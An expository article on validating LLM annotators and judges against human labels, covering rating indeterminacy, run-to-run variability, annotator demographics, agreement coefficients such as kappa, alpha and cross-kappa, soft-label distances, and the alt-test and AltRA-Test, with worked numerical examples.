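A project loses information if each annotator can give only one label, even with a thousand annotators. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) worked out how this loss affects comparisons between people and model judges.

Take the question "Is this comment toxic?" with the options Yes and No. An annotator may find only Yes reasonable, only No, or both, so there are three possible response sets. Let θ (theta) stand for the distribution of these response sets in the population for one item. People who accept only one answer will give that answer. People who accept both have to pick one, and f is the share of them who pick Yes. So:

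- share choosing Yes = share accepting only Yes + f × share accepting both
- share choosing No = share accepting only No + (1 − f) × share accepting both

Guerdan and colleagues write this as O = Fθ. O is the distribution of forced choices, which is all that most datasets contain. The matrix F describes how people pick one option from their response set. Its columns here are (1, 0) for people who accept only Yes, (0, 1) for those who accept only No, and (f, 1 − f) for those who accept both.

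Annotators can give two comments the same forced-choice answers even when they view the comments very differently. Suppose half of the people who accept both answers to item B pick Yes.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Choose Yes when forced | Find Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Item B | 5% | 35% | 60% | 5% + 30% = 35% | 5% + 60% = 65% |

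People hold opposing views on item A and neither side accepts the other's, while most people find either answer acceptable on item B. A platform that hides comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic should hide B and leave A up, but it can't distinguish the two items using the forced choices.

More annotators would not help, because they would only measure the 35% more precisely. Even if we knew that f is one half, the share who find Yes reasonable could be anything from 35% to 70%. Moving equal numbers of people from item A's other two groups into the group that accepts both raises this share, while the share choosing Yes stays at 35%. If f is unknown, the upper limit is 100%, since everyone might accept both answers and 35% might pick Yes.

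The algebra fails because there are three possible response sets and only two answer options. Guerdan and colleagues call a task *underspecified* when it has fewer answer options than response sets. They prove that infinitely many values of θ then fit the same forced choices.

Forced-choice labels can therefore misrepresent how closely a model's reading matches people's. Suppose 60% of people would accept either Yes or No for item B, and 35% choose Yes when they must pick one. Now imagine two model judges that each label the item many times. The first has the same distribution of response sets as people, but always picks No when it would accept both answers. It says Yes in only 5% of forced choices, so it looks like a poor judge. The second accepts only Yes in 35% of runs and only No in the rest. Its forced choices match the human rate exactly, even though it never accepts both answers.

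Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. They chose judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well those judges did later jobs, such as deciding which outputs to hide. Judges chosen with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

The 31% is a worst case, and it partly depends on assumptions about people. The researchers could ask models for their response sets, but the existing human datasets contained only forced choices. They therefore simulated the human response sets, varying how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. An earlier version of the study by Guerdan and colleagues estimated this rate for eight models judging whether summaries were fluent, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The rate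 for people on real tasks is still unknown, but the argument about items A and B does not depend on it.

#### Ways to keep the missing information

The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "Both answers are reasonable", and tell annotators to choose it whenever they accept both. There are then as many options as response sets, so O gives θ directly. "Maybe" or "Not sure" would be worse wording, because people who lack the context to judge would choose it too. For a longer list of labels, annotators can tick every one they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues caution that this may take more effort per item and so cost more.

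A project can instead give annotators a rule for ties, such as "choose Yes if a reasonable reader could find the comment toxic". If everyone follows it, 35% will choose Yes on item A and 65% on item B. The platform then has the number it needs for its filter, but it won't know how many of those who chose Yes would also have accepted No.

A project that already has thousands of forced choices can go back to a sample of items and ask for both a forced choice and a response set. It can then calculate the share of people choosing No who would also have accepted Yes, which Guerdan and colleagues call β (beta). The share who find Yes reasonable is the share who chose Yes plus β times the share who chose No. On item B, 65 of every 100 people chose No, and 30 of those 65 would also have accepted Yes. β is therefore about 0.46, and the share who find Yes reasonable is 35% + 0.46 × 65%, or about 65%.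 On item A, β is 0, so the share stays at 35%.

In the earlier version of the study, a correction estimated from 100 such pairs of answers selected judges almost as well as complete information did. But the simulation held β constant across all the items in a task, as the correction assumes. In the example, β differs between the items. Pooling A and B gives a β of 30 out of 130, or 0.23, and an estimate of 50% for both, which is correct on average but wrong for each item. A small sample may therefore be enough to choose between judges, but identifying which comments are open to two readings requires collecting response sets for those comments.

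The model also assumes that everyone resolves ties in the same way on a given item. If regular players answer No when both answers seem reasonable to them, and newcomers answer Yes, the forced choices will change with the mix of annotators even if nobody's response set changes. A fuller version of the equation allows for slips by adding an error term before the forced choice, but estimating how often people slip requires more evidence, such as second answers from the same people.

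Some projects aim to find out which answer people give when they have to choose, perhaps because the platform's report button offers only Yes and No. Forced choices are the right data for that purpose, but not for learning which readings people would accept.

### Repeated runs of the model

A model's label can change from one run to the next when the text and prompt stay the same. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn against treating such labels as deterministic. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judge models' scores had low reliability across runs. A disagreement between human and model labels in one run can therefore disappear in a second.

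How much a model's labels vary between runs depends partly on its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had two older models label texts five times each for unhelpful patterns of thought. Agreement between runs was 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.52 to 0.54 for GPT-4o at 0.7. In every set-up, though, at least 84% of the texts had a label that appeared in four or more of the five runs. The models often kept the same main label and changed the additional ones, which a single agreement score for the whole task would not show.

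A low temperature hides how close the model was to giving another answer, but high temperatures cause other problems. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), most failed runs came from models that could no longer produce output in the required format. A project should record such failures, because dropping them without reporting it could remove the items the model handled worst.

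A few runs are enough to reveal gross instability but not to show that a label is stable. If a model labels an item "non-toxic" 90% of the time, three runs will all give the same label about 73% of the time, and ten runs will do so about 35% of the time. One way to limit the number of runs is to label every item three times, then add runs for a random sample and for the items on which people and the model differ.

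Some judges also provide the probability of each label directly, which is worth storing along with the top answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently performed better than taking its single most likely score.

Neither kind of number is an estimate of human opinion. If a model outputs "toxic" in 70% of runs, that does not mean 70% of players would choose the same label. Combining several models does not fully solve the problem, according to *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026), which studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Groups of models could produce overall label distributions similar to people's, but they still had their own patterns of disagreement.

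Stable labels can also be wrong. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and its two sets of labels agreed at 0.99. It agreed with a GPT model at 0.80, and both models agreed notably less with crowdworkers. The researchers took this as possible support for their view that the crowd labels were noisy. They may be right, but the two models may also misjudge empathy in the same way.

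Comparing different models can expose tendencies that repeated runs of one model cannot. *EvasionBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to label how directly company managers answered questions on earnings calls. The two models disagreed on 3,645 answers, or 16.1% of the total. They and GPT-5.2 then judged which label was more accurate, and the majority vote became the final label. As judges, Opus favoured "direct" (53.3%), GPT-5.2 favoured "intermediate" (56.7%), and Gemini used "fully evasive" more than the others did (23.5%). Two of the three judges had produced the disputed labels, so the vote is not independent evidence. The separate votes are more useful for diagnosis because they show whether a model leans the same way across the whole task.

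Timing also matters when comparing a model's consistency with a person's. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) had three families of models mark up ancient myths ten times each in fresh sessions, all within one summer. A human expert did the same work three times, five weeks to ten months apart, to limit the effect of memory. The study treats these as two different kinds of reliability, because a person may change their mind over ten months, whereas model runs on the same afternoon measure only randomness in the output.

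The model may also change over ten months. *Goldsmith* (2026) therefore reports the provider's exact identifier for each model, the month of access and the temperature, since a model's everyday name is not enough to reproduce a result. A project that also saves the full prompt and raw output can later tell whether a label changed because the model changed.

### Reasons for the label

Repeated runs cannot show why a model keeps calling "you are awful at this" non-toxic, so the label needs an explanation. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 101 papers on subjective annotation with the methods of qualitative research and recommends asking annotators to explain their labels. Qualitative researchers usually label the material themselves and revise the labels as they learn more, while crowdworkers usually get a fixed list and little reason to think beyond it.

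Wan and colleagues also suggest letting annotators add labels in their own words, piloting the task on a small set of items, and rewarding people for more thoughtful answers. If several people in the pilot write "friendly teasing" next to the game comment, the team has found a gap in its codebook before paying for thousands of labels. Wan and colleagues argue for these steps in a position paper and do not test whether they improve the data.

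A short, structured reason is easier to compare than an essay. Besides marking the decisive words and citing a rule, people and models could state any fact they had to assume. If a person and a model cite the same rule for the game comment, but the person assumes the players are strangers and the model assumes they are friends, the project team can tell that annotators need to see more of the conversation.

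The same format also makes it harder for reviewers to guess which reason came from the model. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* found that models wrote longer explanations than people did and varied their style much less. Reviewers reading free text may recognise the model's answer or mistake its length for quality.

A person who has to justify a label only after learning that the model disagreed may defend it harder or abandon it too easily, so it is better to collect reasons with the first labels, at least for a random sample of items. Writing a reason can change the label, so people and models should give the label and the reason in the same order. The project could also collect labels without reasons for some items and check whether those labels differ.

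### Who the annotators are

Annotators' reasons may not explain why one group finds a comment more threatening than another does, so a project also needs information about the annotators themselves. Wan and colleagues argue for recording experiences, values and beliefs as well as basic demographics. Which attributes are useful depends on the task. For the game comment, whether someone plays regularly or has faced abuse while playing probably matters more than what degree they have.

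Asking annotators about themselves before they label might influence the labels. Schroeder and colleagues asked about race, gender and politics after people had finished labelling. Such answers are also sensitive, which is a good reason to collect only those the project plans to use and to let annotators decline.

Recording annotators' attributes helps only if enough people from each group label the same items. Suppose that 10% of annotators have faced serious abuse in games, and the project randomly assigns five people to each comment. About 59% of comments will have no annotator from that group. The project should instead recruit more people from the group and have several of them label each comment in a shared sample, then weight the results if it also needs an estimate for all players.

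Labels collected this way might show that the model's "non-toxic" labels match those of regular players but not those of people who have faced abuse. Comparing the model with the overall majority would hide this pattern or make it look like a few scattered errors. If only two or three people represent a group, though, the pattern may come from their individual habits.

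## Measuring disagreement when people also disagree with each other

The usual way to score a model annotator is to count how often it matches the majority label for each item. This accuracy is hard to interpret because people don't match the majority perfectly either. If a typical player gives the majority answer 70% of the time on comments like "you are awful at this", a model with 80% accuracy follows the majority better than people do, but 80% would be a poor result on comments where 95% of players agree. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) criticize the lack of an established criterion for a good enough score, such as whether an F1 of 0.6 is sufficient.

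Comparing the model's accuracy with people's is useful, but the comparison is fair only if a person's own vote doesn't count towards the majority they are scored against. Suppose three players label the comment. Each will match the three-person majority 79% of the time on average, partly because each helped to form it. A fourth player with the same habits, whose vote doesn't count, will match it only 61% of the time. The model is in the fourth player's position, so it would seem 18 points worse than the three players even if it labelled exactly as players do. A project can avoid this by leaving out one person at a time and scoring both that person and the model against the others.

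Some researchers don't use a majority label. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five people compare 120 pairs of answers, then scored each judge model against all 600 verdicts. No judge can reach 100% unless the people are unanimous. If three of the five prefer one answer, the best possible score on that pair is 60%. A project should report the highest possible score next to the model's score.

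Dropping the contested items is a worse solution. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), people and models classified news articles about political pressure on the US central bank as hawkish, dovish or not relevant. The paper warns that testing a model only on articles where at least two human raters agree inflates the model's accuracy, because those articles are easier to classify.

### Agreement beyond chance

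Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that two annotators will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose a person and a model label 100 comments:

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: toxic | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Person: not toxic | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments. If both had used each label just as often but scattered their labels at random, they would have agreed on "toxic" for 30% × 20% = 6% of comments and on "not toxic" for 70% × 80% = 56%, or 62% in total. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

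κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

The same formula in terms of disagreement is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), here 1 − 0.20/0.38.

Kappa suits two annotators who each choose one label per item from an unordered list. Its correction for chance agreement makes the most difference when a label is rare. If the person and the model each labeled ten of 100 comments toxic but had none of those ten in common, they would still agree on 80% of the comments, but kappa would be −0.11. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of toxic comments are therefore not directly comparable.

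*Krippendorff's alpha* is also 1 minus observed over expected disagreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. A project can also choose how to measure the distance between two labels. On a five-point scale, for example, it can square the difference, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, which treats the annotators as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate of saying "toxic".

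*NEPSEE* (2026), a collection of sentences from Nepali tweets, shows how much the choice of coefficient matters. Two people labelled the sentences on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. On 4,943 sentences, they chose the same label only 49.5% of the time, and their kappa was 0.289. But their labels were at most one step apart on 95.6% of the sentences and gave opposite sentiments on only 2.4%, so an alpha that accounts for the order of the labels was higher, at 0.625.

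Neither coefficient is the correct one for every purpose. If a project only needs to avoid confusing praise with complaint, the two annotators agree well. If it wants to count positive posts, they don't, because one of them labelled 1,934 sentences positive and the other called 47% of those neutral. A model that also called them neutral would look poor against one annotator and good against the other. The final benchmark leaves out 1,704 sentences on which the annotators differed over whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, about a third of the total, so accuracy on it reveals little about how a model handles that boundary. (Where the two differed only in strength, the benchmark sensibly accepts both labels.)

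When a project collects response sets, annotators can tick several labels, and *Jaccard similarity* gives credit for partial overlap. It is the number of labels both sides chose divided by the number that either side chose. If a person ticks "insult" and "banter" and the model ticks "insult", "banter" and "threat", the similarity is 2/3, although a strict comparison would count the two answers as different. Jaccard doesn't correct for chance, and an annotator who ticks everything can score fairly well. A project can correct for chance by using 1 minus Jaccard as the distance between labels in Krippendorff's alpha.

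In *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators checked which features a car advert mentioned and could accept several at once. Pairs of people gave identical answers only 52.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0.641. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement on the same answers, so this kappa must have given credit for overlapping answers. Kappa between people and the model was slightly higher, at 0.682. But the human figure came from the 108 tasks that two people had done, and the model had labelled all 1,301, so the paper claims only that the model was as reliable as an additional human annotator.

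### Comparing a score with the human baseline

Many researchers judge these coefficients by fixed thresholds and treat 0.6 as the minimum for good data. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that this is unreasonable for subjective tasks with diverse annotators. They cite agreement of 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity in online discussions. A model that agreed with people at 0.35 on such a task would fall below the usual threshold, even though people agree with each other at a similar level.

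A good first step is to compare the model's agreement with each person to people's agreement with one another. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) used models to code posts from PTT, a human forum, and Moltbook, an online community of AI agents. The model agreed with two human annotators at 0.74 and 0.44 on whether a post was gossip, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.53. Because the model agreed with the first annotator more than the second annotator did, these scores give little reason to call its labels mistaken.

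When the same study asked whether replies were off topic, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, but the model agreed with them at only 0.35 and 0.40. Both people rejected the same model labels, nearly all on Moltbook replies that the model had classed as off topic and they considered relevant. This looks much more like a specific error by the model. A kappa of 0.40 alone would not have been enough to distinguish this from the gossip case, where one of the scores was nearly as low.

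Models can share mistakes, so high agreement among them can't replace a human baseline. *Jawboning the Fed* reports agreement of 0.74 among three models and only 0.50 among the human raters, but does not treat this as a sign that the models were more reliable.

A single human agreement score can also combine easy and hard parts of a task. The five people in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* had an alpha of 0.47, but 63% of their disagreements were between calling a tie and choosing a winner. When both people in a pair chose a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68. So a judge that never calls a tie may often disagree with people but rarely prefer the answer they rejected. The researchers excluded a sixth person for agreeing less with the others (0.49, against 0.56 among the rest). I would have reported the results with and without that person, since an unusual annotator may have a valid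 reading.

Baselines also vary within a dataset. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, found that human agreement on one criterion was 0.648 for one task and around 0.24 for the other three. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) grouped items from software engineering tests by how much people agreed on them. For code summaries, overall alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75, but near or below zero in the group with the least consensus.

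Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the researchers formed the group by selecting items on which people disagreed. The group sizes are more informative. Between 45% and 50% of the descriptions of code changes were in the low-consensus group, where alpha was 0.24 to 0.40. Reporting only one overall score would have hidden that people were divided on nearly half of the items.

### Correcting for disagreement on each side

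Comparing several coefficients by eye is awkward when people are inconsistent and the model's labels vary too. An alternative is *cross-replication reliability*, which Wong and colleagues developed for comparing two groups of people who label the same items under slightly different conditions. They tested it on four million judgements of facial expressions by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The calculation also works when one group is people and the other is a model's runs.

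It begins with a *cross-kappa*, written κₓ. For each item, the project pairs every human label with every model label and counts how often they differ. To find the disagreement expected by chance, it pairs human labels with model labels from the whole dataset. Cross-kappa is then 1 minus observed over expected disagreement, as with ordinary kappa. The last step divides it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal reliabilities:

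normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(human reliability × model reliability)

Suppose people agree with one another at 0.40, the model's runs agree with one another at 0.95, and people agree with the model at 0.37. The normalised value is 0.37 / √(0.40 × 0.95) = 0.37 / 0.616 ≈ 0.60.

The square root comes from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Inconsistency on either side lowers the agreement between them, even if both have the same view of each item on average. In this example, two sides with the same average views would agree at only about 0.62. The observed 0.37 is 60% of that, so a real difference remains after allowing for inconsistency. If people and the model had agreed at 0.60, the normalised value would have been 0.97, and inconsistency would have explained nearly all of the disagreement.

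Wong and colleagues show that normalised cross-kappa approximates the correlation between the two groups' average labels for each item, so it treats disagreement within each group as noise. This can be misleading when people fall into two camps. A model that always gives the larger camp's label can score highly even though it reflects the views of nobody in the smaller one.

Normalisation also magnifies errors in cross-kappa when reliability is low. If people agree with each other at only 0.10 and the model's runs agree at 0.95, an error of 0.05 in cross-kappa becomes about 0.16. The project also has to decide what the model's reliability means, since repeated runs measure the consistency of one model, while labels from different models measure how much those models agree.

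In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) used three models as the second group. The models labeled every post in a sample from one Spanish and two English hate speech datasets as hate speech or not, and each post had three human labels.

| Dataset | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 0.784 | 0.195 | 0.357 |
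| HateXplain | 0.510 | 0.244 | 0.412 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.501 | 0.174 | 0.411 |

Piot and colleagues conclude that the models partly capture human labelling patterns but still fall short of human reliability. Normalisation raises the scores from a plain cross-kappa that, calculated back from the formula, is only about 0.12 to 0.15 on each dataset. Much of the increase comes from dividing by the models' low agreement with one another, so the models look closer to people partly because they disagree among themselves.

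The result also depends on how one measures that internal agreement. The table uses the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models. Fleiss' kappa for the same models was 0.045 on DETESTS and slightly negative on the other two datasets. Using it would roughly double the normalised score for DETESTS and leave the score undefined for the other two. The two coefficients differ so much because one model, Mistral Nemo, labelled far more posts as hateful than the others did, and Fleiss' kappa, which treats the annotators as interchangeable, counts that tendency as disagreement.

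Pooling the models also hides differences between them. On HateXplain, Nemo's agreement with individual people was 0.31 to 0.32, while a small DeepSeek model's was about zero. The pooled normalised score of 0.412 describes neither model. A project choosing a model should calculate the score separately for each one, using repeated runs to estimate that model's reliability.

These results are also a poor guide to what a current model could do with a proper codebook, because the models tested were small and compressed and received no definition of hate speech.

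Piot and colleagues also found that a model can rank systems much as people do even when it disagrees with them on individual posts. They simulated classifiers by randomly changing different shares of the human majority labels, then ranked these classifiers by their F1 against the human labels and against each model's labels. The ranking based on Nemo's labels scored at least 0.949 against the human ranking on every dataset, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

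The test was easier because the simulated errors were random. More random errors will generally lower a classifier's score against any labels that are even weakly related to the human ones. DeepSeek's labels on Measuring Hate Speech had a kappa of −0.017 with the human majority, and they produced a largely reversed ranking (−0.747). Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, and a judge that shares a classifier's mistakes could rank it too highly.

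### Distances between soft labels

Average agreement can also look good when a model misses how divided people are on particular comments. If a project has soft labels from both sides, it can measure the distance between them for each item. Three common measures are:

- *Manhattan distance* adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions. Half of it is the share of labels that would have to change for them to match.
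- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no label. (Some researchers report its square root instead.)
- *Wasserstein distance* is for ordered labels. It multiplies the share of labels that has to move by the number of steps it moves, using the cheapest way of turning one distribution into the other.

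If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

In a hypothetical example, annotators label two comments "not toxic", "mildly toxic" or "very toxic". For each comment, 60% choose "not toxic", 20% choose "mildly toxic" and 20% choose "very toxic".

| | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% / 20% / 20% | 60% / 20% / 20% |
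| Model | 70% / 20% / 10% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Majority label on both sides | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Manhattan distance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.015 | 0.236 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Accuracy would count the model as correct on both, although on item D it leaves out the view of 40% of people.

On item C, the model wrongly moved 10% of the labels two steps, from "very toxic" to "not toxic". If it had moved them from "mildly toxic" instead, its distribution would have been 70% / 10% / 20%. The Manhattan and Jensen–Shannon figures would have stayed the same, but the Wasserstein distance would have halved to 0.1. Wasserstein is therefore the better choice for severity scales, provided the project is willing to specify how far apart the steps are. For unordered labels such as emotions, there is no obvious number of steps between "anger" and "fear", so Manhattan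 or Jensen–Shannon is more suitable.

Soft labels from a few people make all these distances look larger than they are. Suppose 70% of all players call a comment toxic, and a model predicts exactly 70%. Five players can only produce splits such as 60/40 or 80/20, so the model's average Manhattan distance from their soft label will be about 0.35, even though its prediction is perfect. Two separate groups of five players would differ from each other by about 0.45 on average. A project should therefore compare the model's distance with the distance between two random groups of its own annotators.

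### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A team that has measured all this may still not know whether it can use the model instead of hiring another person. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, to give a yes-or-no answer. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test leaves out each person in turn. Each time, it checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the person left out does.

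Suppose the test leaves out one player from a group that labelled 100 comments. The model's label matches the other players' labels at least as well as the left-out player's does on 85 comments, and the left-out player's matches at least as well as the model's on 90, with ties counting for both. The model is therefore five points behind. The test allows a margin of 10 points if the model is replacing crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A statistical test then checks whether the results rule out a true shortfall larger than the margin. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests.

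On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed their test with some form of prompt. But the test rewards agreement with the rest of the group, so a model can easily beat an annotator who often disagrees, even if that annotator disagrees because they know more.

The alt-test also needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test, AltRA-Test, asks whether replacing one human label per item with the model's would make a panel of annotators less consistent. It uses a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary with a different set of items. It works as follows:

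1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. This is the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of its labels, chosen at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels and for all the mixed panels, then subtract the human alpha from the mixed one.
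5. Add a margin to this difference to get the *adjusted gap*.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, 300 times in the main experiments, and find the value that 5% of the adjusted gaps fall below. The model passes if this lower quantile is above zero.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of labels in each panel, and k_c = 3 is the panel size for which the researchers chose c. They recommend c = 0.1, which lets disagreement increase by a tenth. The margin shrinks with larger panels because one model label among ten affects alpha less than one among three.

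Suppose human alpha is 0.50 and each panel has three labels. The margin is then 0.1 × (3/3) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.05. If the mixed panels have an alpha of 0.47, the difference is −0.03 and the adjusted gap is +0.02. The model passes only if the lower bootstrap quantile is also above zero. If the adjusted gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02, the quantile will be about −0.01 and the model fails. With four times as many items, the standard deviation would be around 0.01, the quantile would be just above zero, and the same model would pass.

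Something similar happened on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. Human alpha was 0.53, and putting Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels in the panels lowered it to 0.50 under the default prompt. The drop was within the margin of about 0.047, but Gemini still failed the test. A model can therefore fail because the evidence is too uncertain, rather than because it is worse than a person.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95 (47.3%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, since trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

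The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed the test on star ratings for restaurant reviews, where human alpha was 0.72. None passed on the intensity of loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. None passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, even though human alpha was only 0.31, so low human agreement alone does not make the test easy to pass.

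The researchers also ran simulations in which each item had a true label and they controlled how often people and the model got it wrong. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has one right answer and people sometimes get it wrong, but a comment like "you are awful at this" may not have one right answer.

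### What a pass can conceal

When people hardly agree, even a random annotator can pass AltRA-Test. In a panel of three, a random label is in two of the three pairs of labels, so it removes about two thirds of the human alpha. If human alpha is 0.50, the drop is 0.33, well above the margin of 0.05. If human alpha is 0.05, the drop is about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095.

In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets were below that, mostly ones that asked people which of two outputs they preferred, so passes on those datasets mean little. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality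 Annotation* (2026) also notes that low human agreement makes a leave-one-out replacement test unreliable, and applies the warning to its own results.

A model can also pass by following only the majority group. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group, and gave each group its own correct label for every item. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when it was heavily outnumbered, even if they represented its views more accurately than its own members did.

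They suggest running the test separately for each group, and tried this on DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations whose 123 annotators gave their age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test used all the annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 groups, a model has many chances to fail one by chance, so these narrow failures are weak evidence that the models misread that group in particular. But they do show that a model that passes with all the annotators can still fail within one group.

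Replacing a person with a model can also make a panel too consistent. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the mixed panels agreed more than the human ones. This helps researchers who need one dependable label per item. But if they want to know how opinion divides, a model that always gives the most conventional answer will remove some of that variation. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much, but it needs far more data. Even with 300 items, it accepted only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as people.

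The two replacement tests also sometimes give different results. They gave the same result in 68 of the 94 cases where Omar and colleagues could apply both. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. There were no true labels to show which result was right, so a team should choose its test and margin before seeing the results.

None of these measures can show who is right about a particular comment. Kappa, alpha, Jaccard and the soft-label distances stay the same if the person and the model swap labels. The replacement tests distinguish between the two sides, but only because they use the human pool as the standard. Suppose the codebook has an exception for friendly teasing and most players overlook it. A model that applies the exception correctly will lower the panel's agreement and may fail, while one that repeats the players' mistake will pass.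 The scores also cannot predict which label experts would prefer after reading the reasons for both. A project can use the scores to find the comments and groups where people and the model differ most, but someone then has to read those comments.

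## Separating mistakes and unclear instructions from valid alternative readings

Few teams can closely read every comment on which people and a model disagree, but a random sample usually shows where most of the disagreement comes from. A team can put the sample through four checks:

1. Ask both sides to judge their own labels and reasons again, with the codebook and context unchanged.
2. Compare each label with the codebook.
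3. Give both sides any context they lacked.
4. See which disagreements remain and whether they form a pattern.

It is best to run the checks one at a time. Suppose a team rewrites its codebook, adds the full chat and asks for new labels all at once, and an annotator changes the label for "you are awful at this" from toxic to non-toxic. The team can't tell whether the annotator had originally made a mistake, lacked a rule or lacked context. The sample should also include some undisputed items, so that annotators can't infer that an item is disputed from seeing it again.

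### Asking both sides to judge their own labels again

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed this check for human annotators in *VariErr NLI*. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The paper counts a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

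According to the first sentence in one pair, the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece; according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum, and all four later accepted their explanations. One chose entailment, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions cents rather than dollars. Two of the other three accepted this explanation, but the label counts as an error because the annotator who gave the explanation later rejected it.

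Annotators who reject their own earlier explanation may have noticed a mistake, or they may have changed their mind after reading other explanations. A project can separate the two by asking annotators to judge their own explanations before it shows them anyone else's.

The annotators still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations. Of the 878 different labels they gave to the 500 pairs, 129 (about 15%) lost the support of everyone who had chosen them. That share is not a general error rate, because the pairs came from a collection known for disagreement. The average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so many pairs kept more than one label after annotators withdrew their mistakes.

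Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this self-check. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Letting a majority remove labels tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels are mistakes, so the higher figure is not a reason to prefer the judgement of peers.

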